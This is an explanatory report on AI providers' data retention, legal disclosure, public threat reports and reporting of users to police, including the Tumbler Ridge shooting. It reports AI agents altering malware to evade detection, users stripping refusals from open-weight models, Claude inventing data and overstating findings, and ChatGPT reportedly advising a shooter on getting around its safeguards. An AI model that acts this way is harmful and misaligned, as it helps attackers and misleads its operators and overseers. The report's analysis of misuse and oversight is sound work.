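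Where the text goes is less clear. Google requires customers of Fable 5 to turn on sharing of their prompts and answers with Anthropic, while Anthropic tells the same customers that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs inside Google's cloud without copying them out, but a customer who reads only one of the two pages might not realise this.

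Google also uses the term "zero data retention" broadly enough to include some logging. For a version of Gemini 4 with fewer restrictions on security work, it may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's cloud environment. Google says this meets the zero-retention standard for customers with master agreements because the logs stay in their environment and no Google employee may read them.

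Microsoft lets customers with highly confidential work apply to turn off storage and human review for the OpenAI models it sells. OpenAI can't see these customers' prompts either. If Microsoft approves the application, the customer may hold the only record of any misuse.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has no record of its use, because the model runs on other people's machines and sends nothing back. Deleting the original files from the internet does not affect existing copies. Users can also remove any monitoring software that comes with the model or retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

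Hosting companies may still have part of the evidence. Large models need expensive hardware, so many users rent it. Some hosting companies run an open-weight model and sell access to it. They process every prompt and could monitor for misuse much as OpenAI does, if they chose to keep logs and had staff to read them. Others rent out only the machines. They know who is paying and how much computing the customer uses, but they don't normally see the conversations. Smaller models can run on an ordinary laptop without a hosting company.

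Download sites can record which accounts or internet addresses downloaded a model, and some require registration. These records are little help in detecting misuse, because nearly everyone who downloads a popular model has an innocent purpose, and a downloaded copy can be copied any number of times. The records are more useful when someone has altered a model specifically for abuse. The site can remove such a model and may be able to identify who uploaded it.

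Victims have evidence of the harm. Someone who lost money to a dating fraud can give the police the letters, the payment details and the fraudster's phone number. The letters alone rarely show whether a model wrote them, or which one. Police who seize the fraudster's computer may find the model and saved conversations on it, but only after the fraud has succeeded.

Offenders who run their own models sometimes also use a monitored one. Anthropic learned of the Malian surveillance platform, which ran on local models, because its builder had used Claude for the engineering. If the builder had used local models for that work too, Anthropic would have had no record of the project.

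### When the law allows disclosure

The main US statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids companies that hold people's electronic communications from disclosing the contents, but lists exceptions. Congress wrote it with email and data storage in mind, so lawyers can argue about how well it fits a conversation with a model. OpenAI's published policy also sets a general rule against disclosure, with exceptions.

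The legal process police need depends on the data they want. Under the policy that OpenAI (2026) put into force in January, a subpoena is enough for non-content data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details. Investigators can often issue a subpoena without asking a judge. For the conversations themselves, OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent. A judge issues a warrant only on evidence that makes a crime probable. The request must identify the account and the period, and OpenAI hands over only the data requested. OpenAI tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to somebody.

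Routine deletion may destroy evidence before US police can get a warrant, so they can ask a company to preserve an account's data in the meantime. OpenAI will do this for 90 days, and for another 90 if police ask again, but it can't preserve data it has already deleted or never stored.

In an emergency, the Act allows a company to disclose data without a warrant if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the disclosure can't wait. The company doesn't have to disclose anything, but it may also approach the police on its own initiative. When the police make an emergency request, OpenAI asks them to explain the emergency, why there is no time for normal legal process, and how the data would help.

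European users contract with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order authorised by an Irish judge before it gives police user data. Police in France or Germany normally have to go through their governments to get one, though OpenAI sometimes accepts a foreign order directly.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a provider can record. The provider needs a legal basis for holding personal data and must collect no more than its purpose requires. The GDPR sets no maximum number of days for keeping the data, but the provider must delete the data or remove identifying details when it no longer needs them. Preventing fraud can be a legal basis if users' interests don't outweigh it. OpenAI lists monitoring content to prevent misuse among the purposes in its European privacy policy. A provider would find it harder to justify keeping every conversation indefinitely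 in case one turned out to matter.

The GDPR also allows companies to keep records of criminal offences only where EU or national law authorises it. This makes a shared register of suspected offenders harder to defend than a provider's own log of broken rules. A foreign court's order alone does not justify sending personal data out of the EU, but the GDPR allows disclosure to protect someone's life.

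### How often governments ask

Governments made 794 requests to OpenAI for user data in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Two years earlier, OpenAI had received 37.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
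| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

These figures do not measure misuse, because police may want a suspect's chats, as they would a search history, to investigate a crime in which AI played no part. The increase probably reflects both ChatGPT's growth and more detectives learning that they can request chats.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. Over the same six months, Anthropic received two content requests, 20 non-content requests and no emergency requests, and provided data in nine cases. These totals exclude US national security demands because the law allows companies to publish those only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range was 0 to 249.

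### The case for short retention and the case for long retention

The best argument for short retention is that a provider can't lose, misuse or surrender data it doesn't have. If it promises to delete data later, a court order, a hack or a change of policy may come first. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to erase. *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI* (Gross, 2026) adds that another judge upheld a separate order in January 2026 compelling OpenAI to hand over material. The users had done nothing wrong and had no part in the dispute. OpenAI's zero-retention customers were unaffected because the company had nothing of theirs to preserve.

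Investigators need providers to keep records for a long time because they usually start with a tip or one suspicious request, then look back at what else the account did and which other accounts behaved like it. Anthropic argues that a provider can't do this if it checks each exchange and immediately discards it. Records can also protect customers whose API keys are stolen, as in the case linked to ShinyHunters, because the provider can compare the thieves' traffic with the customer's usual activity.

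Keeping logs for 30 days is a compromise between safety and privacy. The logs would cover all three weeks of the stolen-key attack if somebody noticed it within about a week of its end, but 30 days is too short for work on a biological weapon, for which OpenAI assumed an attacker would need weeks or months of help, unless a classifier flagged something early and extended the retention period. Anthropic has justified its 30-day logs by describing kinds of attack, but it has not said how many attacks it has caught using them, so it is hard to judge how much safety customers get in return for their privacy.

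In their newer systems, the two companies try to satisfy both sides by separating scanning from storage. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that the scanning software still has to decrypt and read the text, so a promise that employees can't see it doesn't cover the company's systems. Neither company had published an independent audit when that piece appeared in August. OpenAI has since issued a technical white paper.

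In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who works at OpenAI, argues for technical guarantees that could answer part of this objection. The proposed tools include confidential computing, in which a processor protects data even from the machine's operator, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software is running. A customer could then check that the scanner was the one the provider had described, but would still have to trust the provider's definition of misuse.

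These systems also leave the provider's investigators with less evidence. A warning sent to the customer is useful if an employee is misusing the model or someone has stolen a password, but not if the customer is the attacker. If an attacker splits an operation between two customers' systems, OpenAI might receive two labels reading "cyber, high severity" and have no text to show that they are connected.

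## What do the public threat reports contain, and how far can they be trusted?

Providers' public threat reports consist mostly of case studies that describe who misused a model, as far as investigators could tell, and what they did with it. The provider holds most of the evidence because hardly anyone else can read the conversations. Outsiders can check a case only if it left traces elsewhere, such as a website, a news story or malware on a victim's computer.

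### A Russian espionage case

One detailed case in Anthropic's September 2026 report concerns a Russian-speaking espionage group that the company calls GTG-20006. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's internal label for people it has seen abusing AI, which lets investigators track attackers whose names they don't know. Malpedia, an online library of malware research, lists 37 of these labels under the report but omits GTG-20006, so the report covers at least 38.

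The group spied on governments, armed forces and defence companies, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's investigators found that it had attacked, scouted or planned to attack more than 20 organisations. The group copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. It used AI at every stage, and the human operators stepped in mainly to refine the automated routines. When security software began to recognise the group's malware, AI agents altered it until the software no longer recognised it.

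Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the group. A classifier may have flagged an account, or a partner may have passed on a tip, and the difference matters for judging how well the company's monitoring works. Anthropic clearly investigated the group in depth, since it can describe the group's targets, its tools and the routines the group built for its AI agents.

Anthropic is cautious in its attribution. One operator spoke Russian and used the online name "JackPoterz", and the group's methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. "Consistent with" is a weaker claim than "carried out by" and leaves open the possibility that, for example, the group was a contractor.

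Anthropic describes its response in the same general terms it uses for every case and doesn't say when it stopped GTG-20006. The report came out on 10 September 2026 and covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public may have heard of the group within weeks or as much as nine months later. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) relayed the findings the same day, using the words "allegedly" and "suspected". The timeline is clearer for the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. Anthropic detected it in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them, and published its findings in November.

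Microsoft's research supports one part of the GTG-20006 case. In July 2026, Microsoft described attacks, which it named CaptiveCrunch, on guests who used hotel wifi, and Anthropic identified the same method in GTG-20006's work. This makes it more likely that the attacks happened as Anthropic describes, but it does not show how much of the work Claude did.

Anthropic also published indicators of compromise for the case. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. They are more useful to defenders than a description of the attack, but file fingerprints go out of date quickly when a group keeps rebuilding its malware.

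### Estimating what AI added

Anthropic also tries to estimate uplift, meaning how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it. It considers whether AI helped them move faster, reach more victims or get further into each victim's systems.

Some figures in the reports show how quickly attackers worked with AI, but there is no record of how the same people would have done without it. Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another criminal operation attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic believes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is an expert estimate, not a measurement.

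The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* concluded that AI had made attacks cheaper in the hacking cases but had not produced new kinds of attack. For some groups, investigators might be able to compare the cost and effort of attacks before and after the group began using AI. If GTG-20006 is Midnight Blizzard, for example, investigators who have followed that group for years could compare how quickly it replaced its tools in each period.

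### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't show how common a kind of misuse is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found these accounts, and the analysis includes only those Anthropic knew enough about.

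The team first wrote a summary of what each account had done. It then matched the actions in the summary to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

| Part of the score | Maximum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
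| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and the type of access used |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

Claude itself graded technical skill, based on the account's prompts and use of tools.

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware, a step in preparing an attack. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

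The most widely quoted result is that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for riskier work, though they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher can rise without attackers becoming more dangerous. Suppose Anthropic had banned 400 accounts in the first half, of which 134 were medium risk or higher. If the second half had the same number of risky accounts but 160 fewer low-risk ones, perhaps because filters now stopped more of them before they did much, the share would rise from 33% to 56%. The shift in what attackers asked for is better evidence that they became more dangerous. Observations of attackers listing the accounts on a network they had entered rose by 8.9%, while those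 of attackers building tools fell by 12%. Still, these changes are much smaller than the rise in risk scores.

The scoring could also have exaggerated the rise. Coding tools such as Claude Code get more points than ordinary chat, so a move to Claude Code would raise scores even if users wanted the same help. This effect is probably small, because Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between accounts that used different interfaces. Changes to the classifiers are harder to rule out. If Anthropic retrained them during the year, the same behaviour could have received different impact scores in the two halves.

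An account's technical skill and the number of techniques it used were poor guides to its risk. Skill correlated at 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques correlated at 0.27 with the whole score. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 Chinese campaign, scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it had AI carry out many steps in a row with little human direction. ATT&CK has no code for that, so the study could not count it in the other 831 accounts.

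Verizon included some of these results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but they still come from Anthropic's data and coding.

### How other companies' reports differ

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft start from different evidence, so their reports can't be added together.

| Reports | Where the evidence comes from | How they describe impact | Indicators of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude accounts | Speed, scale and depth | Yes, for several hacking cases |
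| OpenAI, February 2026 | ChatGPT accounts and public websites | A scale of 1 to 6 for influence campaigns, words for fraud | Names of some websites, but no list |
| Google's threat tracker | Gemini, break-ins at other organisations, Google's own research | In words, such as "productivity gains" | For registered users |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers seven cases: two frauds, one apparent attempt to recruit US officials and four influence campaigns. OpenAI also publishes shorter reports on one or two cases. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* appeared in August 2026, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign, followed in October.

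Google's tracker draws on Gemini accounts and on the work of Mandiant, a Google company that organisations call in after a break-in, so Google can often see an attack from the victim's side. One edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers Google Threat Intelligence Group's findings on both Gemini and tools that Google does not run. AI's role is less certain when investigators have an attack tool but not the conversation that produced it, because they have to infer that role. Google has announced the first case in which it believes somebody used AI to develop an attack tool for a previously unknown software flaw, and said that its discovery may have prevented a large attack. iAfrica reported that Google gives indicators of compromise to registered users, who can search their own networks for them.

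Microsoft also starts from the attacker. It organised its first report, in 2024, by hacking group and described in words how each one used AI. The hotel attacks show the strength of this approach, because Microsoft could publish on them two months before Anthropic explained Claude's role in them.

### How OpenAI grades impact

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to grade influence campaigns by how far their material spreads. Ben Nimmo, now the company's principal investigator, devised the scale before he joined. Categories 1 to 3 range from a single group on one platform to several communities on several platforms. A campaign reaches Category 4 when mainstream media pick it up, and Category 5 when prominent people amplify it. Category 6 covers campaigns that lead to a policy change or another concrete response, or that call for violence.

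In February, OpenAI put two campaigns at the low end of Category 4. The campaigns' Facebook pages had attracted little attention, but news sites in Argentina and several African countries had published their articles. In October, OpenAI graded the Iranian campaign's articles and social media comments separately, giving a 4 to the articles, which were published under fake journalists' names, and a 2 to the comments.

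The Russian campaign of October, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", was the first it had rated Category 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. People who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and it warned readers not to take the operators' claims at face value.

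The high grade is based on public evidence that anyone can look up, which is better than the operators' word. For example, the operators claimed to have sent a fake official email telling schools in Lima to hold events that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording about water supplies in La Paz that the Bolivian government publicly denied.

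Later evidence can make a campaign's grade look different. In October 2024, OpenAI placed a campaign called Stop News in Category 3, largely because of its apparent partnerships. When OpenAI (2025) returned to the campaign, the main X account of its Newstop Africa brand had only 172 followers, and OpenAI saw no evidence that its videos had any wider effect.

The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anybody's mind or how much AI helped. For example, OpenAI found in February that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network, had generated seven posts with one prompt, six of which appeared on different X accounts. One received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The accounts' existing audiences probably mattered much more than the AI-written text.

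OpenAI has no comparable scale for fraud. In February it described a fake dating agency, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised to young Indonesian men and then demanded ever larger payments. One letter asked a victim for about $12,000. OpenAI estimated that the scheme was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. But most of its evidence came from what the fraudsters typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their claims or see victims' bank records, which could show the losses. The other fraud used fake law firms to target people who had already lost money to scammers. There is some outside confirmation of this one, because the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms had issued public warnings about it.

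### Who was behind it?

Attribution can mean identifying an account's country, its user, or the organisation that user works for. Providers often have good evidence of the country but much less of the organisation.

Some users reveal what they are doing. One person in the dating fraud asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". More often, investigators combine small clues. In the February recruitment case, the users claimed to work for a consultancy in Hong Kong, but they wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China and were mostly active during mainland office hours. OpenAI judged that the accounts likely originated in China. It did not name an agency, and it could not tell whether the users had sent the emails they drafted.

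Even when a provider knows a lot about the individuals involved, it may not know who they work for. Anthropic traced one Chinese-speaking hacking group to Changsha, identified two members as undergraduates and learned that one was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. It called their work espionage but named no government body behind it. Students could leave much the same record whether they were working for a state or trying to impress an employer.

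OpenAI was similarly careful about Dark Clark, attributing the campaign to Russian operators but not to a particular agency. Johnson notes that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more than about any other Russian organisation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw this as a sign of a connection. The frequent questions do suggest one, but a rival or customer of Politology might ask them too.

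Outsiders can seldom repeat this reasoning because they can't see the prompts, but they can sometimes test its results. For example, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement told ChatGPT about a campaign that had spread false news of a dissident's death, with fake photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a campaign in 2023, before OpenAI published the case. OpenAI also found public posts that matched some of the user's other claims, but acknowledged that it could not prove or disprove all of them.

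Attributing attacks may become harder. Investigators used to treat a highly skilled attack as a hint that a state was responsible. Anthropic no longer considers skill a reliable sign, because AI now lets individuals run operations that once needed a well-funded team.

### What companies choose to publish

Anthropic picked its September cases because they were notable and new, so nobody can use them to tell whether fraud or espionage is growing. To do that, outsiders would need to know how many cases the company investigated and how it chose among them.

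Publishing also serves the companies' interests. A provider can use a report to advertise its vigilance and its models' capabilities, or to support its position in a political argument. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, described Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT in a campaign against American data centres. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI is not a neutral party, because it is raising huge sums to build data centres. However, OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving opposition to the data centres, and it rated the campaigns only 1 and 2. Anthropic has a similar interest when it accuses Chinese competitors of copying Claude through distillation.

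A company's statements about its newest products also need careful reading. Anthropic reports that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it credits safeguards with greatly reducing these models' ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks. The safeguards may well have helped, but attackers also had much less opportunity to misuse these models than older ones. Fable only became available in June, near the end of the period the report covers, and Mythos 5 was open only to approved partners.

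The reports include facts that embarrass the companies. OpenAI disclosed that its model refused a user's request to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but later polished the same user's progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Such admissions make a report more credible, but they can't show whether the company left out worse cases.

### The dispute over the November 2025 report

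Outsiders challenged Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002 more than any other threat report. Anthropic described GTG-1002 as a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 companies and government bodies and had broken into a small number of them. It said AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the attacks ran "literally with the click of a button", with people involved only at a few critical points.

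*Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* reported that security researchers quickly questioned Anthropic's account. A central complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, so other companies could not look for the attackers or check the story. Critics also noted that the attackers had relied on widely available hacking tools, and some dismissed the report as marketing. Others doubted that attackers could get such dependable work from a model that often made mistakes for ordinary users.

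Anthropic partly supported this last point in its own report, where it acknowledged that Claude had sometimes overstated its findings or invented data, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The company also corrected its online summary a day after publication. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

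The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. Suppose AI runs nearly all of an attack's 1,000 commands, while a person approves five key decisions, including whom to attack and whether to continue. Counting hours of work or important decisions would give quite different percentages from counting commands.

Anthropic's most substantial response to its critics was the further detail it published later. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues described which stages of the attack the AI had handled by itself and how it had adapted to systems it did not expect. They also said that a person had directed the final removal of stolen data. The September 2026 report included indicators of compromise for other attackers, which met the critics' main complaint for those cases. It also attributed the 2025 campaign to a *suspected* state-sponsored group, which was more cautious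 than Anthropic's original wording.

The GTG-1002 case has little independent confirmation. MITRE added the campaign to its catalogue and attributed it to an actor with a "likely China nexus". The entry follows Anthropic's account closely, so it does not show that anyone else investigated the attack.

A separate case provides stronger outside evidence that attackers can use Claude in this way. A Chinese-speaking attacker targeted South Korean banks with Claude agents and an AI security-testing tool. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of BleepingComputer's reporting, researchers found records of the attacker's Claude Code sessions in folders the attacker had left open on the internet. The researchers therefore did not have to rely on Anthropic to learn that Claude was involved.

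## When does a provider report a user to the police or a child-protection body?

Providers do not report most of the users they ban to the police. OpenAI says most of its enforcement involves only the company and the user, even when it bans someone for violence. US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material, but companies mostly set their own rules for reporting threats of violence. Those rules drew little public attention until February 2026, when a person whose account OpenAI had banned killed eight people in Canada.

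### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that runs a national reporting system called the CyberTipline. A company must report as soon as it reasonably can after learning of the material. A large company that deliberately fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense. Companies must also preserve what they report for a year, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep deleted chats for 30 days.

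The law does not require a company to look for such material, so a provider with no detection system could report almost nothing and still comply. A high number of reports may therefore mean that a company searches carefully rather than that its product attracts more offenders.

At OpenAI, a report usually starts with an automated check. The company uses hash-matching to detect images already flagged by its own child safety team or held in a library kept by Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools. It also runs a Thorn classifier to find images that nobody has catalogued. According to OpenAI, its child safety team reports every instance to NCMEC, whether an upload or a request, and immediately bans the account.

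A report can include the image and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to a law enforcement agency, which investigates. If there is evidence that somebody is still abusing a child or producing new material, OpenAI sends NCMEC a supplemental report with more detail.

OpenAI's counts have risen steeply:

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content reported |
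|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The 2024 figures come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, which summarises a WIRED article. Between the first two periods, the number of reports rose 79-fold but the number of items only 23-fold. An average report covered more than three items in 2024 and about one in 2025. OpenAI had probably begun to file items separately, which would make the number of reports grow faster than the amount of material it found. Over the following year, reports and items both rose by about 69%.

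Filing habits can't explain the whole increase. ChatGPT gained many users in this period, which probably led to more uploads, and OpenAI may also have become better at finding the material. OpenAI released its video app Sora in September 2025, so Sora played no part in the first jump. NCMEC had already seen a similar rise across all companies. According to the WIRED article, reports involving generative AI grew by 1,325%, or about fourteenfold, between 2023 and 2024.

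These figures don't show how many offenders or children are involved, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user, or about one image that turns up in several accounts. OpenAI also doesn't separate old photographs that people uploaded from images they tried to make with AI. Google and other large AI companies publish their own totals but don't specify how many of their reports involve AI, so nobody can use the totals to compare the companies' models.

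### Are the reports useful to investigators?

Sending more reports to NCMEC helps children only if somebody can act on them. Police and the non-profits that handle these cases already struggle with the volume, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026). Neither NCMEC nor the police appear to have published an assessment of how often OpenAI's reports lead to an arrest or the rescue of a child.

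AI-generated images make investigations harder. Investigators may spend days looking for a child who does not exist, or stop looking for a real child because they think a photograph is synthetic. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a new image classifier in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* and offered it free to vetted organisations. The classifier, which NCMEC helped to train and evaluate, gives a separate signal when an image may be AI-generated.

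OpenAI estimates that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 showed abuse. The new one would flag 520 and still find roughly 100, which would raise the share of correct flags from 10% to about 19% and spare reviewers a lot of distressing and unnecessary work.

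Results at the first outside companies varied. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video-making service, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. The figures measure different things, since a company may have reasons not to ban a user whose image it flagged.

A report is also more useful if it explains how the user got the image. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* of April 2026 proposed changes to state laws and company practice so investigators could act on reports faster. One proposal, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*, is to include in reports the prompts a user typed to make the material. Prompts could show that the user was describing a child they knew, which an image alone might not.

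US constitutional law also affects how useful a report is to police. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that police had needed a warrant to open images that Google reported after an automatic match, because no Google employee had looked at them first. Other federal courts have disagreed. Where the ruling applies, reporting large numbers of files without human review adds a step before police can view them.

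Under measures OpenAI announced in November, ChatGPT can warn a user who searches for abuse material, explain the consequences and point them to specialist help. OpenAI then removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. Repeated attempts may lead to closure of the account and a report to the authorities. OpenAI developed this approach with organisations that work to prevent offending, because some people will stop if they get help early. The approach seems to conflict with OpenAI's earlier statement that it reports every instance and bans the user at once, unless the company treats searching for material as less serious than asking ChatGPT to create it.

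### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

There is no equivalent of NCMEC for threats of violence. US law generally allows but does not require a provider to call the police in an emergency, so the decision depends on the company's own threshold. The most closely examined such decision concerns a ChatGPT user from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it.

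O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to the letter, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time, so the case did not meet its threshold. The *Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police. Second-hand accounts of that report differ on who made the decision. The Decoder writes that management decided against a referral, whereas Fortune (2026) writes that the employees themselves decided.

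The user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not connect the two accounts until the police had released the user's name.

On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the 18-year-old user killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home. The shooter then killed five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before dying by suicide. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that another 27 people were injured.

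OpenAI says it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) on its own initiative after the attack. British Columbia objects to the timing, though its account is compatible with OpenAI's. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flagged Tumbler Ridge Suspect in 2025*, provincial officials say OpenAI did not mention the flagged account when they met on 11 February, and asked for an RCMP contact only the next day.

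In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter. Fortune reported that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California, where the company is based. Witnesses to the attack announced 30 more lawsuits in early September. Eby blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims. It argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because they involved the province's police, mental-health care, gun rules and schools, and many of the witnesses and records were there.

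British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral, that the company's leaders refused, and that OpenAI later turned down the province's request for the chat records. In reply, OpenAI called the shooting "an unspeakable tragedy" and said it remained committed to working with governments and police, but did not address the specific allegations.

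Three days later, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published the first public report on the chats, by Mark Follman, who had reviewed large parts of both accounts. Follman found that ChatGPT sometimes refused violent requests but also advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Follman says OpenAI declined to answer any of his questions.

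The public record therefore mixes statements of quite different strength:

| Statement | Who makes it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reviewed and banned the first account in June 2025 and did not tell the police | OpenAI | The company acknowledges it |
| The shooter later used a second account | OpenAI | The company acknowledges it |
| Some staff wanted to alert the police | *Wall Street Journal* | Press report |
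| The review team recommended a referral and leaders refused | British Columbia | Allegation that no court has tested |
| ChatGPT helped the shooter to avoid its safeguards | *Mother Jones* | Press report based on the chats |
| A call to the police could have prevented the attack | British Columbia | Allegation that no court has tested |
| OpenAI's systems flagged the second account | Nobody | Unknown |

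It will be hard to settle whether a call to the police would have made a difference, even with all the records. The RCMP would have had eight months to act, but officers can only do what the law and the evidence allow, and disturbing chats might have justified only a visit. A visit could still have alerted the family, a doctor or the school, but none of this was possible because OpenAI did not contact the police.

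It is still not known whether OpenAI's filters flagged the second account, and this matters as much as the decision in June. If they didn't, the company failed to detect the later chats, and a lower threshold for calling the police would not have helped with them. If they did, the company had another chance to act much closer to the attack.

### How OpenAI decides now

OpenAI had begun to change its criteria before the case became public. O'Leary wrote on 26 February that the company had brought in mental-health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago" to refine them. She added that the revised criteria would have led OpenAI to refer the account it banned in June 2025.

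Under the new test, which the company published in April 2026, it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Under the earlier test, as O'Leary described it, reviewers looked for planning. A reviewer can now refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date, if other signs point to danger. The change makes sense because a person has little reason to tell a chatbot the whole plan.

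Few cases reach that stage. OpenAI's reviewers send only those with signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk against structured criteria that OpenAI's April post does not list. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

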